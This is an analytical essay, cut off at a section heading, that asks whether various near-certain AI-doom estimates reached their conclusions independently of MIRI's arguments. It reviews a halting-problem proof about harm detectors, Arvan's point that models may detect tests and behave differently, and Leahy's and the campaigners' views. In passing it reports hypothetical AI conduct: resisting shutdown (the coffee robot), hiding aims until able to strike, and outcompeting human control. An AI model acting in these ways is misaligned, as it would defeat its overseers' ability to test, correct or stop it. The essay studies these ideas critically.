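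His near-certainty is less independent of MIRI than his argument is. He told Rutt that he was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky because his case includes Yudkowsky's arguments and adds others. He expects slow selection to keep the world in a state where an AI that deliberately seeks power could appear at any time. If MIRI's arguments are wrong, his estimate depends entirely on the unproved step about control.

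Another part of Landry's case relies on a premise he shares with MIRI. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* summarises a dialogue in which Landry argues that people could survive only behind a barrier separating their environment from the machines'. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and a single pinhole could be fatal. People would have to offer something in return, but machines would be better at physical and mental work and would not need people in order to reproduce. The machines would therefore have no reason to maintain the barrier.

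A reader objected that this only restates the usual alignment problem, since an AI won't care about people unless somebody makes it care. She was right, because an AI that valued people for their own sake would not need anything from them in return. Landry's side replied that when beings get their energy and materials in such different ways, their aims must diverge, which repeats the argument from selection.

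### The harm detector

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer an actual proof. They start from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. They show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would provide such a method:

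1. Suppose the detector exists. Given any program and its input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs for ever.
4. The detector's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect detector.

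For example, T might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and the new program might launch missiles if T finds one. The detector would have to settle the conjecture to classify that program as dangerous or safe.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't imply that any particular AI is dangerous, or even that nobody can show it to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, the existential risk centre in Cambridge that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, where anyone can see what the program will do. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

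Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, so that checking it would mean checking every program. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also work through any program by hand, but that doesn't make people completely unpredictable.

The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious detector that sometimes answers "don't know". If it approved only programs it could prove harmless and blocked the rest, it would never let a harmful one through. Engineers already use such proofs for some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling. But the detector would also block many harmless programs, and perhaps every superintelligence worth having. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such methods could work for a machine whose input is the state of the whole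 world. They may well be right, but their doubt is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

They write that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day. They think it is unclear whether superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense. At best, they expect "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Someone could accept their whole paper and still put the chance of doom at one in a million.

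They give no estimate of their own. They thank the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson for his comments on the paper, and Rutt gave Aaronson's estimate of the risk as 2%. Aaronson understands the halting problem, so a person can evidently understand it without expecting doom.

Alfonseca and colleagues worked at universities and institutes in Spain, Germany, Chile and the United States. Their proof builds on Turing's work and on that of Henry Rice, who generalised Turing's result in 1953. But they took their question largely from Nick Bostrom. They use his definition of superintelligence and his list of ways to control one, and they also cite Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. They posted their first version in July 2016, two years after Bostrom's book came out. Although their mathematics is independent of MIRI, their decision to apply it to superintelligence probably isn't.

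### Passing every test so far

In a 2024 paper in *AI & Society*, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, calls alignment a fool's errand and argues that no amount of testing can establish that a language model is aligned. He adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Similarly, a model that has behaved well in every test may have learned to behave well always, or only until some new condition occurs. Arvan points out that for every good rule that fits the test results, infinitely many bad ones fit them too.

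He is right that tests alone can't distinguish these rules. An aligned model and a model that misbehaves only in untested conditions would both pass every test, so a perfect record doesn't change the odds between them.

But the argument doesn't support Arvan's further conclusion that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment. That would follow if every rule were equally likely at the start, since the bad rules far outnumber the good ones. The same assumption would make it almost certain that the next emerald won't be green. People expect green emeralds because they have reasons to think some rules are more likely than others. To show that a model has probably learned a bad rule, Arvan would need evidence about how training works, such as examples of models that detect tests and behave differently in them.

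Even if he were right about misalignment, extinction would not follow, because his definition of misalignment covers even a model that insults a user in unforeseen circumstances. He compares AI to people, whose good behaviour nobody can guarantee either, and proposes managing it as societies manage people, with incentives, deterrents and force. He gives no probability of catastrophe, and his proposal assumes that people could restrain a misaligned AI, which Yampolskiy denies. His argument would support doom only with added premises, like MIRI's, about why a misaligned AI would seek power and why nobody could stop it.

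Arvan draws his reasoning from the philosophy of science and language, including a puzzle Goodman published in the 1950s, but applies it to a question from AI research.

### How much the three arguments add

| Argument | Difference from MIRI's case | Origin | Conclusion about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Ellen | Selection replaces planning, and alignment would not last | Probably began outside, then developed in contact with alignment writing | Near-certain, probably within centuries, if people build self-sufficient machines |
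| Alfonseca and colleagues | A proof about testing programs | Proof from Turing and Rice, question from Bostrom | No estimate |
| Arvan | A problem about evidence from tests | Philosophy, applied to a question from AI research | No estimate |

These arguments are also less independent of one another, and of Yampolskiy's, than their authors' backgrounds suggest. Landry, Yampolskiy, and Alfonseca and colleagues all use Rice's theorem. The theorem is true, but they all face the same difficulty in getting from "no method works for every program" to "no method will work for this AI". Their agreement on that step adds little evidence, as in Barnett's example of millions of people who all judge a chicken's sex from its strut.

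Some of them also know one another. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a meeting in June 2025 at Yampolskiy's university in Louisville, with Yampolskiy and Landry among the participants and Ellen among the organisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, had offered it a grant. Anders Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, planned a talk there on the theoretical limits to control, titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The meeting came too late to explain how Yampolskiy and Landry reached their views, but anything they have published since then is weaker evidence of separate thinking.

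## Did the founders of AI companies reach near-certainty separately?

Connor Leahy is the only founder of an AI company on the public lists of near-certain estimates, and he probably did not reach his estimate separately from MIRI. Years of building AI models and meeting the people who run AI companies gave him his own reasons to expect superintelligence soon and to doubt that anyone will wait until it is safe. But he knew MIRI's account of why superintelligence would kill everyone by 2020, four years before the interview that compilers cite for his 90%. Other founders heard the same account, one of them from Yudkowsky in person, and their estimates stayed far below 90%.

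### How Leahy came to the subject

In one account of his early interest, Leahy doesn't name anything he had read. The account comes from Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), a German interview that discusses events of mid-2026 despite its listed date. As a teenager he wanted to cure diseases and decided that the best way was to understand intelligence and automate science. At 16 or 17 he set out to build what people now call AGI. He then realised that a machine able to cure cancer would also be dangerous, and that he didn't know how anyone could control it. By 19 or 20 he had decided to work on this problem, though he expected it to become urgent only around 2040.

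Leahy was 31 in mid-2026, so he reached that point in about 2014 or 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Yudkowsky's essays had already been online for years. Leahy may still have thought of the problem himself, as Norbert Wiener did. But worrying about control as a teenager is very different from believing there is a 90% chance of doom, and the earliest records of his adult views show that he had learned a lot from MIRI's circle by then.

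One of those records, preserved in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*, is the list of topics from a November 2020 panel discussion. It includes orthogonality, instrumental convergence, inner and outer alignment, and "robust delegation", the problem of building a successor smarter than yourself that still does what you want. Two MIRI researchers had introduced that last term in 2018, and few people who didn't read MIRI's work would have used it. The discussion's title includes the phrase "AGI fire alarm", the subject of a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky. The following spring, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, Leahy named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as founders of the ideas behind alignment.

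Leahy also learned from others. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, an interview from about 2022, he describes a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off for the same reason as MIRI's ball-moving AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularized this example, and Leahy had discussed Russell's book *Human Compatible* in an interview in January 2021.

### What building models taught him

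*connor leahy*, an anonymous profile by prometheusroot, gives the best reason for treating Leahy's view as independent. It contrasts Yudkowsky, who speaks from philosophy, with Leahy, who "speaks from having trained the things". In 2019, Leahy built his own copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The next year he joked on a chat server that it would be fun to copy its much larger successor, GPT-3. Someone took him seriously, which led to EleutherAI, a volunteer group with no budget that trained its models on donated computers.

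This work changed his mind about how soon AGI would come. According to the topic list, he had thought in 2017 that deep learning, the method behind these models, was dead. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but was about a hundred times larger, and it could translate, summarise and write stories without being built for those tasks. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that he now saw a direct path to AGI. He put the chance that the first truly dangerous AI would be a large model of this kind at 10–30%, which is a cautious estimate and not a P(doom).

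He also learned how easily a technique spreads. He told the Open Source Initiative that if "a few hackers in a cave" could build such models, the Russian government certainly could. He thought OpenAI had done nearly all the damage when it published its paper on GPT-3, because everyone then knew that making models larger worked. His experience is first-hand evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that other companies would soon be able to match whichever one built a dangerous AI first.

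None of this experience is direct evidence of what a superintelligence would want. EleutherAI's models didn't plot to escape or resist being switched off, and Leahy said in 2021 that GPT-3 was no threat to humanity's existence, which he thought made it a good subject for experiments. His belief that a stronger system would turn against people came from arguments like the one about the coffee robot, which he could have made without training any models.

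People with more experience of the same technology also reached much lower estimates. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he co-founded Anthropic, and his highest published figure is 25%. Benjamin Mann, who helped write the GPT-3 paper and also co-founded Anthropic, said 0–10% in July 2025. If training large models were enough to show that doom is nearly certain, Amodei and Mann should have reached that conclusion too.

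GPT-3 also alarmed Gabriel Alfour, a French programmer who had designed a programming language and founded a cryptocurrency consultancy. According to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, he had expected AI mainly to speed up technological progress, but became worried after using the model. He then studied the subject and joined EleutherAI, where he met Leahy. He seems to have first become alarmed independently, but he worked out the implications in a group that Leahy had deliberately used to spread ideas about alignment among engineers. Leahy later said that five of the group's core members had changed jobs because of it, four of them going into alignment.

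### Solvable in a hundred years

In 2022 Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, a London company that did alignment research and planned to fund it by selling software. In an interview that year, Leahy said he expected to die because of AI and meant to have a great time trying to prevent it.

Leahy spent part of the interview defending Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which said that humanity would almost certainly not survive and that people should aim to "die with dignity" by improving its chances even slightly. Some readers took this as giving up, but Leahy thought it was practical advice for people who might otherwise talk themselves into something desperate, such as blowing up the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. He compared it to training an AI by giving it partial credit for partial progress, arguing that people who count only complete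 victory tend to despair or do something stupid.

On alignment, Leahy first said he disagreed with Yudkowsky because he thought the problem was solvable. He then corrected himself, saying that Yudkowsky also thought it was solvable but doubted that anyone would solve it in time. Leahy mostly agreed. He was sure that people could solve it in a hundred years, but not in five, with hardly anyone working on it and no way to test a solution without risking everyone's lives. This is MIRI's position, and Leahy evidently knew it well enough to notice that he had misstated it.

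Some of his agreement may also have come from trust in Yudkowsky. He credited Yudkowsky with seeing truths that other people's minds resist, which he called "antimemes", and with finding ways to convey them. Readers of the interview complained that he never said what most of these truths were. People who believe that someone sees important things that are hard to put into words have a reason to defer to that person, because they can't check an unstated argument.

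Leahy described Conjecture as a "decorrelated bet", meaning that its research was different enough from other groups' that it might succeed where they failed. That may have been true of its methods, but it recruited its first staff almost entirely through one post on LessWrong, so its view of the problem could still have come from the same place as everyone else's.

Conjecture did have its own plan, "CoEm" (cognitive emulation), which was to build AI that reasons in ways people can follow and is no more intelligent than they are. Leahy was promoting it by June 2023, when he appeared on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Someone who merely repeated Yudkowsky's views would have had little reason to start a company around a different approach. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, then closed it and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban on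 superintelligence.

MIRI had also moved from research to campaigning, but Conjecture's failure is weaker evidence than MIRI's that alignment is hard. Leahy told Everlast AI that Conjecture had done some good work and that the money wasn't there. Running out of money after about four years is mostly evidence that the work is hard to fund.

### *The Compendium*

Leahy and Alfour set out their full case in *The Compendium* (2024), a book-length argument for readers without technical training. They wrote it with Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI. The five work closely together and agreed on the text, so it gives an outsider something closer to one opinion than five.

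For Leahy's 90%, compilers cite his interview with the Future of Life Institute about this document. The topics included the motives of AI companies and the need for a science of intelligence. Leahy has discussed many of the same topics in later interviews, and the table compares the case he makes there with MIRI's.

| Premise | Leahy's version | Relation to MIRI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands AI models | Engineers grow them from data and can't read what results | Same, with support from his own work |
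| Intelligence brings power | People control the planet because they are cleverer than chimpanzees | Same |
| AI would not care about people | It doesn't love us, and we would be in its way | Same |
| AI could improve itself | Each generation builds a better one without human help | Same, originally from I. J. Good |
| How people lose control | AI outcompetes them, while companies protect it for its profits | Different |
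| Companies won't stop | Their leaders want to transform humanity, and investors want to replace workers | Similar conclusion, with more from his own contacts |
| Too little safety work | Spending on making AI stronger is about a hundred times greater | Similar, with his own experience of raising money |

The most original part of Leahy's argument is his account of how people lose control. MIRI often describes an AI that hides its aims until it can strike. Leahy instead asks people to imagine pulling the plug on Google. It has no single plug because its programs run on servers all over the world, and anyone who tried to shut it down would meet lawyers and security guards. He expects the first superintelligences to make enormous sums for their owners, who would defend them in the same way.

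After that, Leahy thinks, no employer would have a reason to hire a human for anything an AI could do. Billions of AIs might trade and fight among themselves, while people still needed food, space and energy. "Who pays for that?" he asked Everlast AI. He expects humanity to lose control well before it dies out, perhaps one year earlier or perhaps twenty. This scenario could happen even if AI improved steadily and never deceived anyone, so Leahy could be right about the danger even if MIRI were wrong about the rapid jump and concealment.

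Leahy's argument still depends on a premise he shares with MIRI, that a more intelligent AI would want our resources and wouldn't mind what happens to us. Chimpanzees lost control of the planet long ago and are still alive, partly because some people care about them. Leahy acknowledges this but says an AI would have no such feelings. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), he makes the same assumption when he imagines a more intelligent species that wants our resources and asks "who would win?"

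A theorist would find it harder to get the evidence he has about the companies. He says he has had dinner with Amodei and has spoken many times to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. He describes many people at AI companies as transhumanists who want technology to replace or improve humanity, and says "It's really like a religion to them". He also says that when he told other companies' chief executives about Conjecture's work, all they asked was "how many workers can I fire if I buy your product?"

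This is useful testimony, but his opinion of these people has changed a great deal. In 2022 he said that people working on AGI were overwhelmingly reasonable, and he was encouraged that Altman answered his messages. His current view may be more accurate because he has known them for four more years. But he also now works for an organisation that wants to make their main project illegal, which probably affects how he describes them.

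### What he says now

In 2026 Leahy is mainly calling for a ban on superintelligence. On Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he compared the present course to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, when the sensible thing is to pull over. He was open to the idea that people might learn to control superintelligence if the best scientists, mathematicians and philosophers worked on it for three generations. MIRI also estimated in 2025 that this would take several generations.

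He gave no new percentage there, but he told Everlast AI how likely he thought it was that even stopping AI immediately would come too late. He first said 30–40%, then 10–20%, and finally "maybe 10%", which shows how rough these figures are.

The answer also suggests that his 90% was partly a forecast about politics. Suppose he thinks doom is 10% likely if AI development stops now and 99% likely if it continues. To get 90% overall, he would have to give a stop only one chance in ten:

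0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90.

If he thought a stop had a 50% chance, the total would be about 55%. He says more than 80% of the people he meets in Washington, including politicians and their staff, come away alarmed after half an hour. His 2024 estimate may therefore be out of date, even if he has not changed his mind about superintelligence.

In July 2026, Leahy talked to the journalist Robert Wright (2026) in *The Ideology Behind AI (Robert Wright & Connor Leahy)*. According to the outline of their conversation, he called superintelligence a worse bet than Russian roulette. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17% of the time, so Amodei's 25% estimate would also make superintelligence a worse bet.

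### Founders who heard the same arguments

| Founder | Company | Estimate | Date | Early contact with MIRI's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | EleutherAI, Conjecture | 90% or more | November 2024 | Read MIRI's work by 2020 |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | 5–50% | May 2011 | Spoke at MIRI's conference in 2010 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Debated Yudkowsky in 2013 |
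| Elon Musk | xAI | 10–20% | 2024 | Recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | No figure | October 2025 | Recommended Bostrom's book in 2015 |

Legg knew MIRI's ideas before almost any other founder. In 2008 MIRI's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research on machine intelligence. He gave his estimate on LessWrong in 2011, though one public list dates it to 2025, apparently because the compiler recorded the day they looked it up. The estimate is too old and its range too wide to be much of a guide to what he thinks today.

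Musk and Altman became interested in AI risk partly through *Superintelligence*. Musk warned in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and gave $10 million to Max Tegmark's institute the next year. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December they helped found OpenAI. In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and played a critical part in the decision to start the company. When an interviewer asked Altman for his P(doom) in 2025, he said only that it was big enough to take seriously.

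These men accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous and concluded that they, or at least somebody careful, should build it. Exposure to MIRI's arguments doesn't produce near-certainty by itself, so Leahy must have added something, such as his own judgement or greater trust in Yudkowsky.

### Does money explain the difference?

Leahy thinks AI executives say whatever makes them money. He told Everlast AI that they describe AI to the public as a helpful tool but promise investors that it will replace all human labour. He compared reassurances from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, to an oil executive's denials of climate change. If he is right, outsiders can learn very little from the founders' lower estimates, because the founders would give low estimates whether or not doom was coming.

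This explanation doesn't fit Amodei's case well, because he already doubted an important part of the argument when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, as a scientist at Stanford with no AI company to protect. The typical AI researcher in the large survey also said only 5%, so Amodei and Musk are telling customers and regulators that their products are several times more dangerous than most of the field believes. Some critics think such warnings are a form of advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. If so, commercial interest could raise a founder's estimate as easily as lower it.

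The objection applies better to Emad Mostaque. He founded Stability AI, which makes image generators, and put the chance of AI doom at 50% in December 2024, nine months after stepping down as its chief executive. But he had publicly supported a pause in AI development while running the company, so his departure may have had little to do with his estimate.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Conjecture needed investors and donors who believed AI was dangerous, and Leahy's job now is to persuade politicians that it is. But he was worried about AI before he had a company to fund. He had already tried to make GPT-2 safer, and EleutherAI refused cash donations. He could also probably earn far more by helping an AI company make its models stronger. Reputation may matter more than pay, because a campaigner who became less worried would disappoint colleagues and an audience. Even so, Leahy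 wouldn't need a 90% estimate to justify a ban, since 20% would be enough for most people.

Career choice probably explains more of the gap between founders' estimates and those of people at places like ControlAI than dishonesty does. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone is unlikely to start a company to build it, while someone who thinks the risk is 15% may feel that a careful company could help. The first person is much more likely to end up at a place like ControlAI, so the two groups will give very different numbers even if everyone is sincere.

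A rough calculation shows how much weight the other founders deserve. Suppose an outsider starts at 10%, and suppose again that a well-informed person would endorse near-certain doom 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Leahy's endorsement multiplies the odds by 3, and each founder who declines to endorse it multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or a half. If Leahy and the four other founders in the table all judged separately, their views would together move the outsider from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that the four's interests and career choices make them likely to decline anyway, 90% of the time if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. Their refusals are then very weak evidence, and the outsider ends at about 21%.

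Both results treat some of the founders' views as more independent than they were, because Leahy had learned much of his case from MIRI and the other four had influenced one another. But an outsider can't count Leahy's estimate in full and ignore the rest without good evidence that the four would have rejected near-certainty whatever the truth was. Amodei's doubts in 2013 are evidence against that.

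## Where did pause and stop campaigners get their estimates?

Most of the best-known campaigners against superintelligence are not near-certain of doom. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI says 40%, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says 50–60%, and Robert Miles thinks anyone above 90% is overconfident. The exception is the protest group Stop AI, which announced a figure above 99% in 2024. One of its organisers defended that figure with arguments from Forrest Landry and Roman Yampolskiy, so it adds little independent evidence to their estimates.

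| Campaigner | Stated estimate | First contact with the idea | Influences they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI | 40%, allowing for a pause | About 2016 or 2017 | GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Holly Elmore, PauseAI US | 50–60%, allowing for a pause | About 2014 | Effective altruism, ChatGPT |
| Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, Stop AI | Above 99% (the group's figure) | Reichstadter at college, about 2000 | ChatGPT (Reichstadter) |
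| Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | No public figure | Unknown | Warnings from AI experts |
| Robert Miles, YouTube educator | 10–90% | As an undergraduate | Yudkowsky, Bostrom |

### Estimates that allow for a pause

Meindertsma's 40% may be compatible with Yudkowsky's view because it already accounts for a possible pause, a qualification included in PauseAI's list since at least 2024. It is a forecast about both AI and politics, whereas Yudkowsky's best-known claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence.

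Meindertsma's estimate might fall from 40% to 5% if governments signed a ban he trusted, without any change in his technical views. Such a ban would give Yudkowsky no reason to change his mind about what a superintelligence would do.

Meindertsma's estimate also depends on how long a pause would last. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he asks for a halt until AI is "provably safe", meaning mathematically guaranteed not to do things like escape human control. He says he isn't convinced anyone can build such a system, and doesn't know exactly how to define it. If nobody can build one, much of the 60% he gives to avoiding doom depends on governments enforcing the halt forever.

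Elmore broke down her estimate in a mid-2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She put doom at 50–60%, up from a lower figure that she couldn't remember, and "us getting lucky somehow" at 15–20%. That leaves 20–35% for people deliberately preventing disaster. If all the lucky outcomes are in worlds where somebody builds a superintelligence, the chance of doom in those worlds is between 71% (50/70) and 80% (60/75).

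But she also said that PauseAI US and MIRI both think trying to build superintelligence now would be "almost guaranteed" to end very badly. Her answers are consistent only if much of the luck consists of nobody managing to build one, perhaps because progress stalls. She told Shapira that she doesn't really think in these percentages, so the mismatch may not mean much. Her case for a pause doesn't depend on the exact number, since she would find a much smaller risk intolerable.

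### How they heard the argument

Miles learned most directly from Yudkowsky. He became interested in AI as a student at the University of Nottingham and decided that AGI would probably arrive in his lifetime and "would not go well by default". He started a PhD in AI to work on the problem, then left to explain it to the public. Shapira says Miles left in 2011, three years before *Superintelligence* came out, so he probably read Yudkowsky's essays before Bostrom's book. By 2021 he was collaborating with MIRI, according to Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021).

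Some of his arguments are easy to trace. He suggests that humans may be the least intelligent species capable of building a technological civilisation, which would leave a lot of room for machines to be more intelligent than us. Bostrom makes the same point in very similar words in *Superintelligence*.

Miles has also made up his own mind on some points. He told Shapira that he finds the problem more tractable than MIRI does. He said his technical views are fairly stable, while his expectations about politics vary with his blood sugar and sleep. He also noted that a P(doom) can affect the outcome it predicts, because if everybody believed doom was 99% likely, they would do something about it and the true probability would be lower.

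Elmore came to AI safety through effective altruism. According to London Futurists, she has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to research wild animal welfare at a think tank. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she heard about AI safety from effective altruists for ten years but began working on it only in April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause. She admits she hadn't thought very deeply about alignment before that. She concluded from ChatGPT that no major barrier stood in the way of much stronger AI, and from polls that the public would support a pause.

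Her view of the danger therefore combines arguments from a community that included many of Yudkowsky's followers with an event that everybody saw. She has since broken with that community, and complains that Yudkowsky took too long to support a treaty. She also doubts that engineers could ever make an AI safe by design without governments to keep it that way. MIRI treats alignment as a technical problem that people could solve with enough time, so she did not copy her whole position from MIRI. But this disagreement is mostly about the remedy, and is weaker evidence about whether she tested the case for doom.

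Meindertsma's sources are harder to identify. For about seven years, he thought AI safety was an interesting problem for somebody else to solve. Then, because of GPT-3 and GPT-4, he came to believe that AI might kill him and his family. The models changed how soon he expected the danger, but he had already learned why a superintelligence might be dangerous.

In an article with Otto Barten, another Dutch campaigner, Meindertsma uses the same chess comparison as Yampolskiy, with Magnus Carlsen as the stronger player. Yudkowsky had used it in 2008, with Garry Kasparov in that role. Many people use the comparison, so Meindertsma may have picked it up from someone else, but it probably reached him, directly or indirectly, from Yudkowsky's circle.

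Newer campaigners are even less likely to have reached their views independently of MIRI. Elmore says she hears every day about people who joined PauseAI because they read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and her group held launch events for the book. PauseAI's web page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* says that an AI could have any goal, from calculating pi to curing cancer, and would probably seek more resources whatever the goal was. These claims, known as the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, are two of MIRI's premises, and a visitor may accept them without having heard of MIRI.

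### Campaigns that rely on other people's arguments

Reichstadter and Kirchner met through PauseAI and started Stop AI in 2024, though the group says it removed both the following year, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Reichstadter may have been worried before MIRI was. He first learned of the risk around 2000, while studying mathematics and physics, according to SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. At the time, Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and expected it to be moral. If Reichstadter remembers the date correctly, he must have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from someone like Vernor Vinge.

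However, Reichstadter's early worry about AI doesn't show that he had an estimate then. He told Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, that his fears became more concrete after ChatGPT came out in 2022, and by then MIRI's case was widely available. He also has fears that are not central to MIRI's case, such as AI-designed biological weapons and machines gradually replacing people in governments. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview during his protest outside Anthropic, he says Stop AI's founding principle is that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build. He told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits the company is putting people's lives at risk. Amodei's 25% estimate is enough for that argument, so Reichstadter doesn't need a 99% estimate to object to Anthropic's work.

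Stop AI gave its own figure in an October 2024 press release, putting the probability of AGI causing human extinction above 99%. Its reason was that nobody can prove that an AGI won't eventually want something that kills us. This is the same jump from "no guarantee" to "almost certain" that weakens Yampolskiy's case. The press release also cited surveys in which AI experts put the risk at 14–30%. One organiser explained the difference by saying that AI researchers don't want to believe their profession will end the world.

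Remmelt Ellen, another organiser, was not satisfied with either argument. He replied that researchers might just as easily exaggerate the risk, and called the press release's main argument "a reasoning leap". To fill the gap, he used substrate-needs convergence, the argument he had developed with Landry, and cited Yampolskiy's work on the limits of control. In the discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, he said he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof and was relying on the reasoning of a researcher he worked with, which he had "probed" himself. That researcher was then working with Anders Sandberg on a formal model, so Stop AI had published its 99% estimate before the model was ready.

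Ellen's probing may add some evidence, but an outsider who has already counted Ellen and Landry should not count Stop AI as well. The organisers disagreed about when extinction would come. Ellen was talking about the long term and thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year. Morgan reports that Ellen later asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. People who knew Kirchner say he believed that smarter-than-human AI was imminent and would almost certainly end human life.

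Miotti doesn't seem to have published an estimate, although he runs one of the main campaigns for a ban and co-wrote *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy. His organisation, ControlAI, mostly points to other people's warnings. Its *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* relies on a 2023 statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies. The signatories call for the world to make the risk of extinction a priority, but give no probability. ControlAI's home page features a warning from Yampolskiy that people can't control what they can't comprehend. Anyone who counts Miotti's conviction in addition to Hinton's and Yampolskiy's is probably counting some of the same evidence twice.

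Miotti doesn't seem to share Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible. According to *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, ControlAI's policy plan ends with a phase called "Flourishing", in which people use very powerful AI that engineers have designed to be safe.

### What a campaigner's conviction adds

Campaigners can fairly reply that several of them have technical training and judged the arguments for themselves. Meindertsma is a software and database engineer, and he told Clearer Thinking that many people at PauseAI's early protests were AI or software engineers. Miles did part of a doctorate in AI. Elmore trained in evolutionary biology, which should help her judge MIRI's comparison between natural selection and AI training.

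Technical training helps most with claims in the field it covers. In 2024 Meindertsma worried that AI would learn to find unknown security flaws in software. He said such a flaw cost about $100,000 to find, and that if AI cut the price to a few cents, attackers could exploit many of them in the weeks defenders need to repair their systems. Two years later, Miotti reported in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit critical flaws in every major operating system.

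Meindertsma correctly predicted what AI would be able to do, and he had the right background to do so. But his experience with databases doesn't help him much in judging whether a superintelligence would want to get rid of people. On that question he is closer to the weak judges whose agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

His agreement may be even weaker evidence than that to someone who noticed him because he runs a campaign. Suppose 5,000 software engineers hear MIRI's argument, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being alarmed enough to start a campaign if the argument is wrong, and a 2 in 1,000 chance if it is right. The probability that at least one of them starts a campaign is 99.3% if the argument is wrong and nearly 100% if it is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.007, so a campaign founded by some engineer is almost no evidence for the argument. An outsider would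 learn much more from the share of all 5,000 who were convinced, or from the engineer's own reasons.

Campaigners may have more to add on whether governments will act. Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington to talk to elected officials, and according to ControlAI's official biography of Andrea Miotti, over 100 lawmakers support its campaign in the British parliament. Few alignment researchers have as much experience of persuading politicians. But campaigners mostly hear from politicians who are willing to meet them, and a lawmaker can support a campaign much more easily than a government can enforce a treaty.

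Campaigners also have a reason to be hopeful about politics. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that people may be more willing to believe very bad news if they also hear about something they can do to prevent it. A campaign is therefore easier to run if its leaders believe both that the danger is severe and that a pause is achievable, which may help explain why their estimates are often in the middle of the range.

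If Elmore convinced an outsider that a ban was likely, the outsider should lower his overall P(doom), but he would have no new reason to think that people could survive a superintelligence.

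## What do scientists outside MIRI's circle estimate, and on what grounds?

Very few scientists outside MIRI's circle are near-certain of doom. Apart from Roman Yampolskiy, the best known is Max Tegmark, who puts the chance above 90% if governments leave AI unregulated. Several computer scientists estimate 75–85%, largely because they expect AI to outcompete people, an argument much less influenced by Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton's own estimate is above 50%, and the typical AI researcher's was about 5% in the last large survey.

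### Tegmark's 90%

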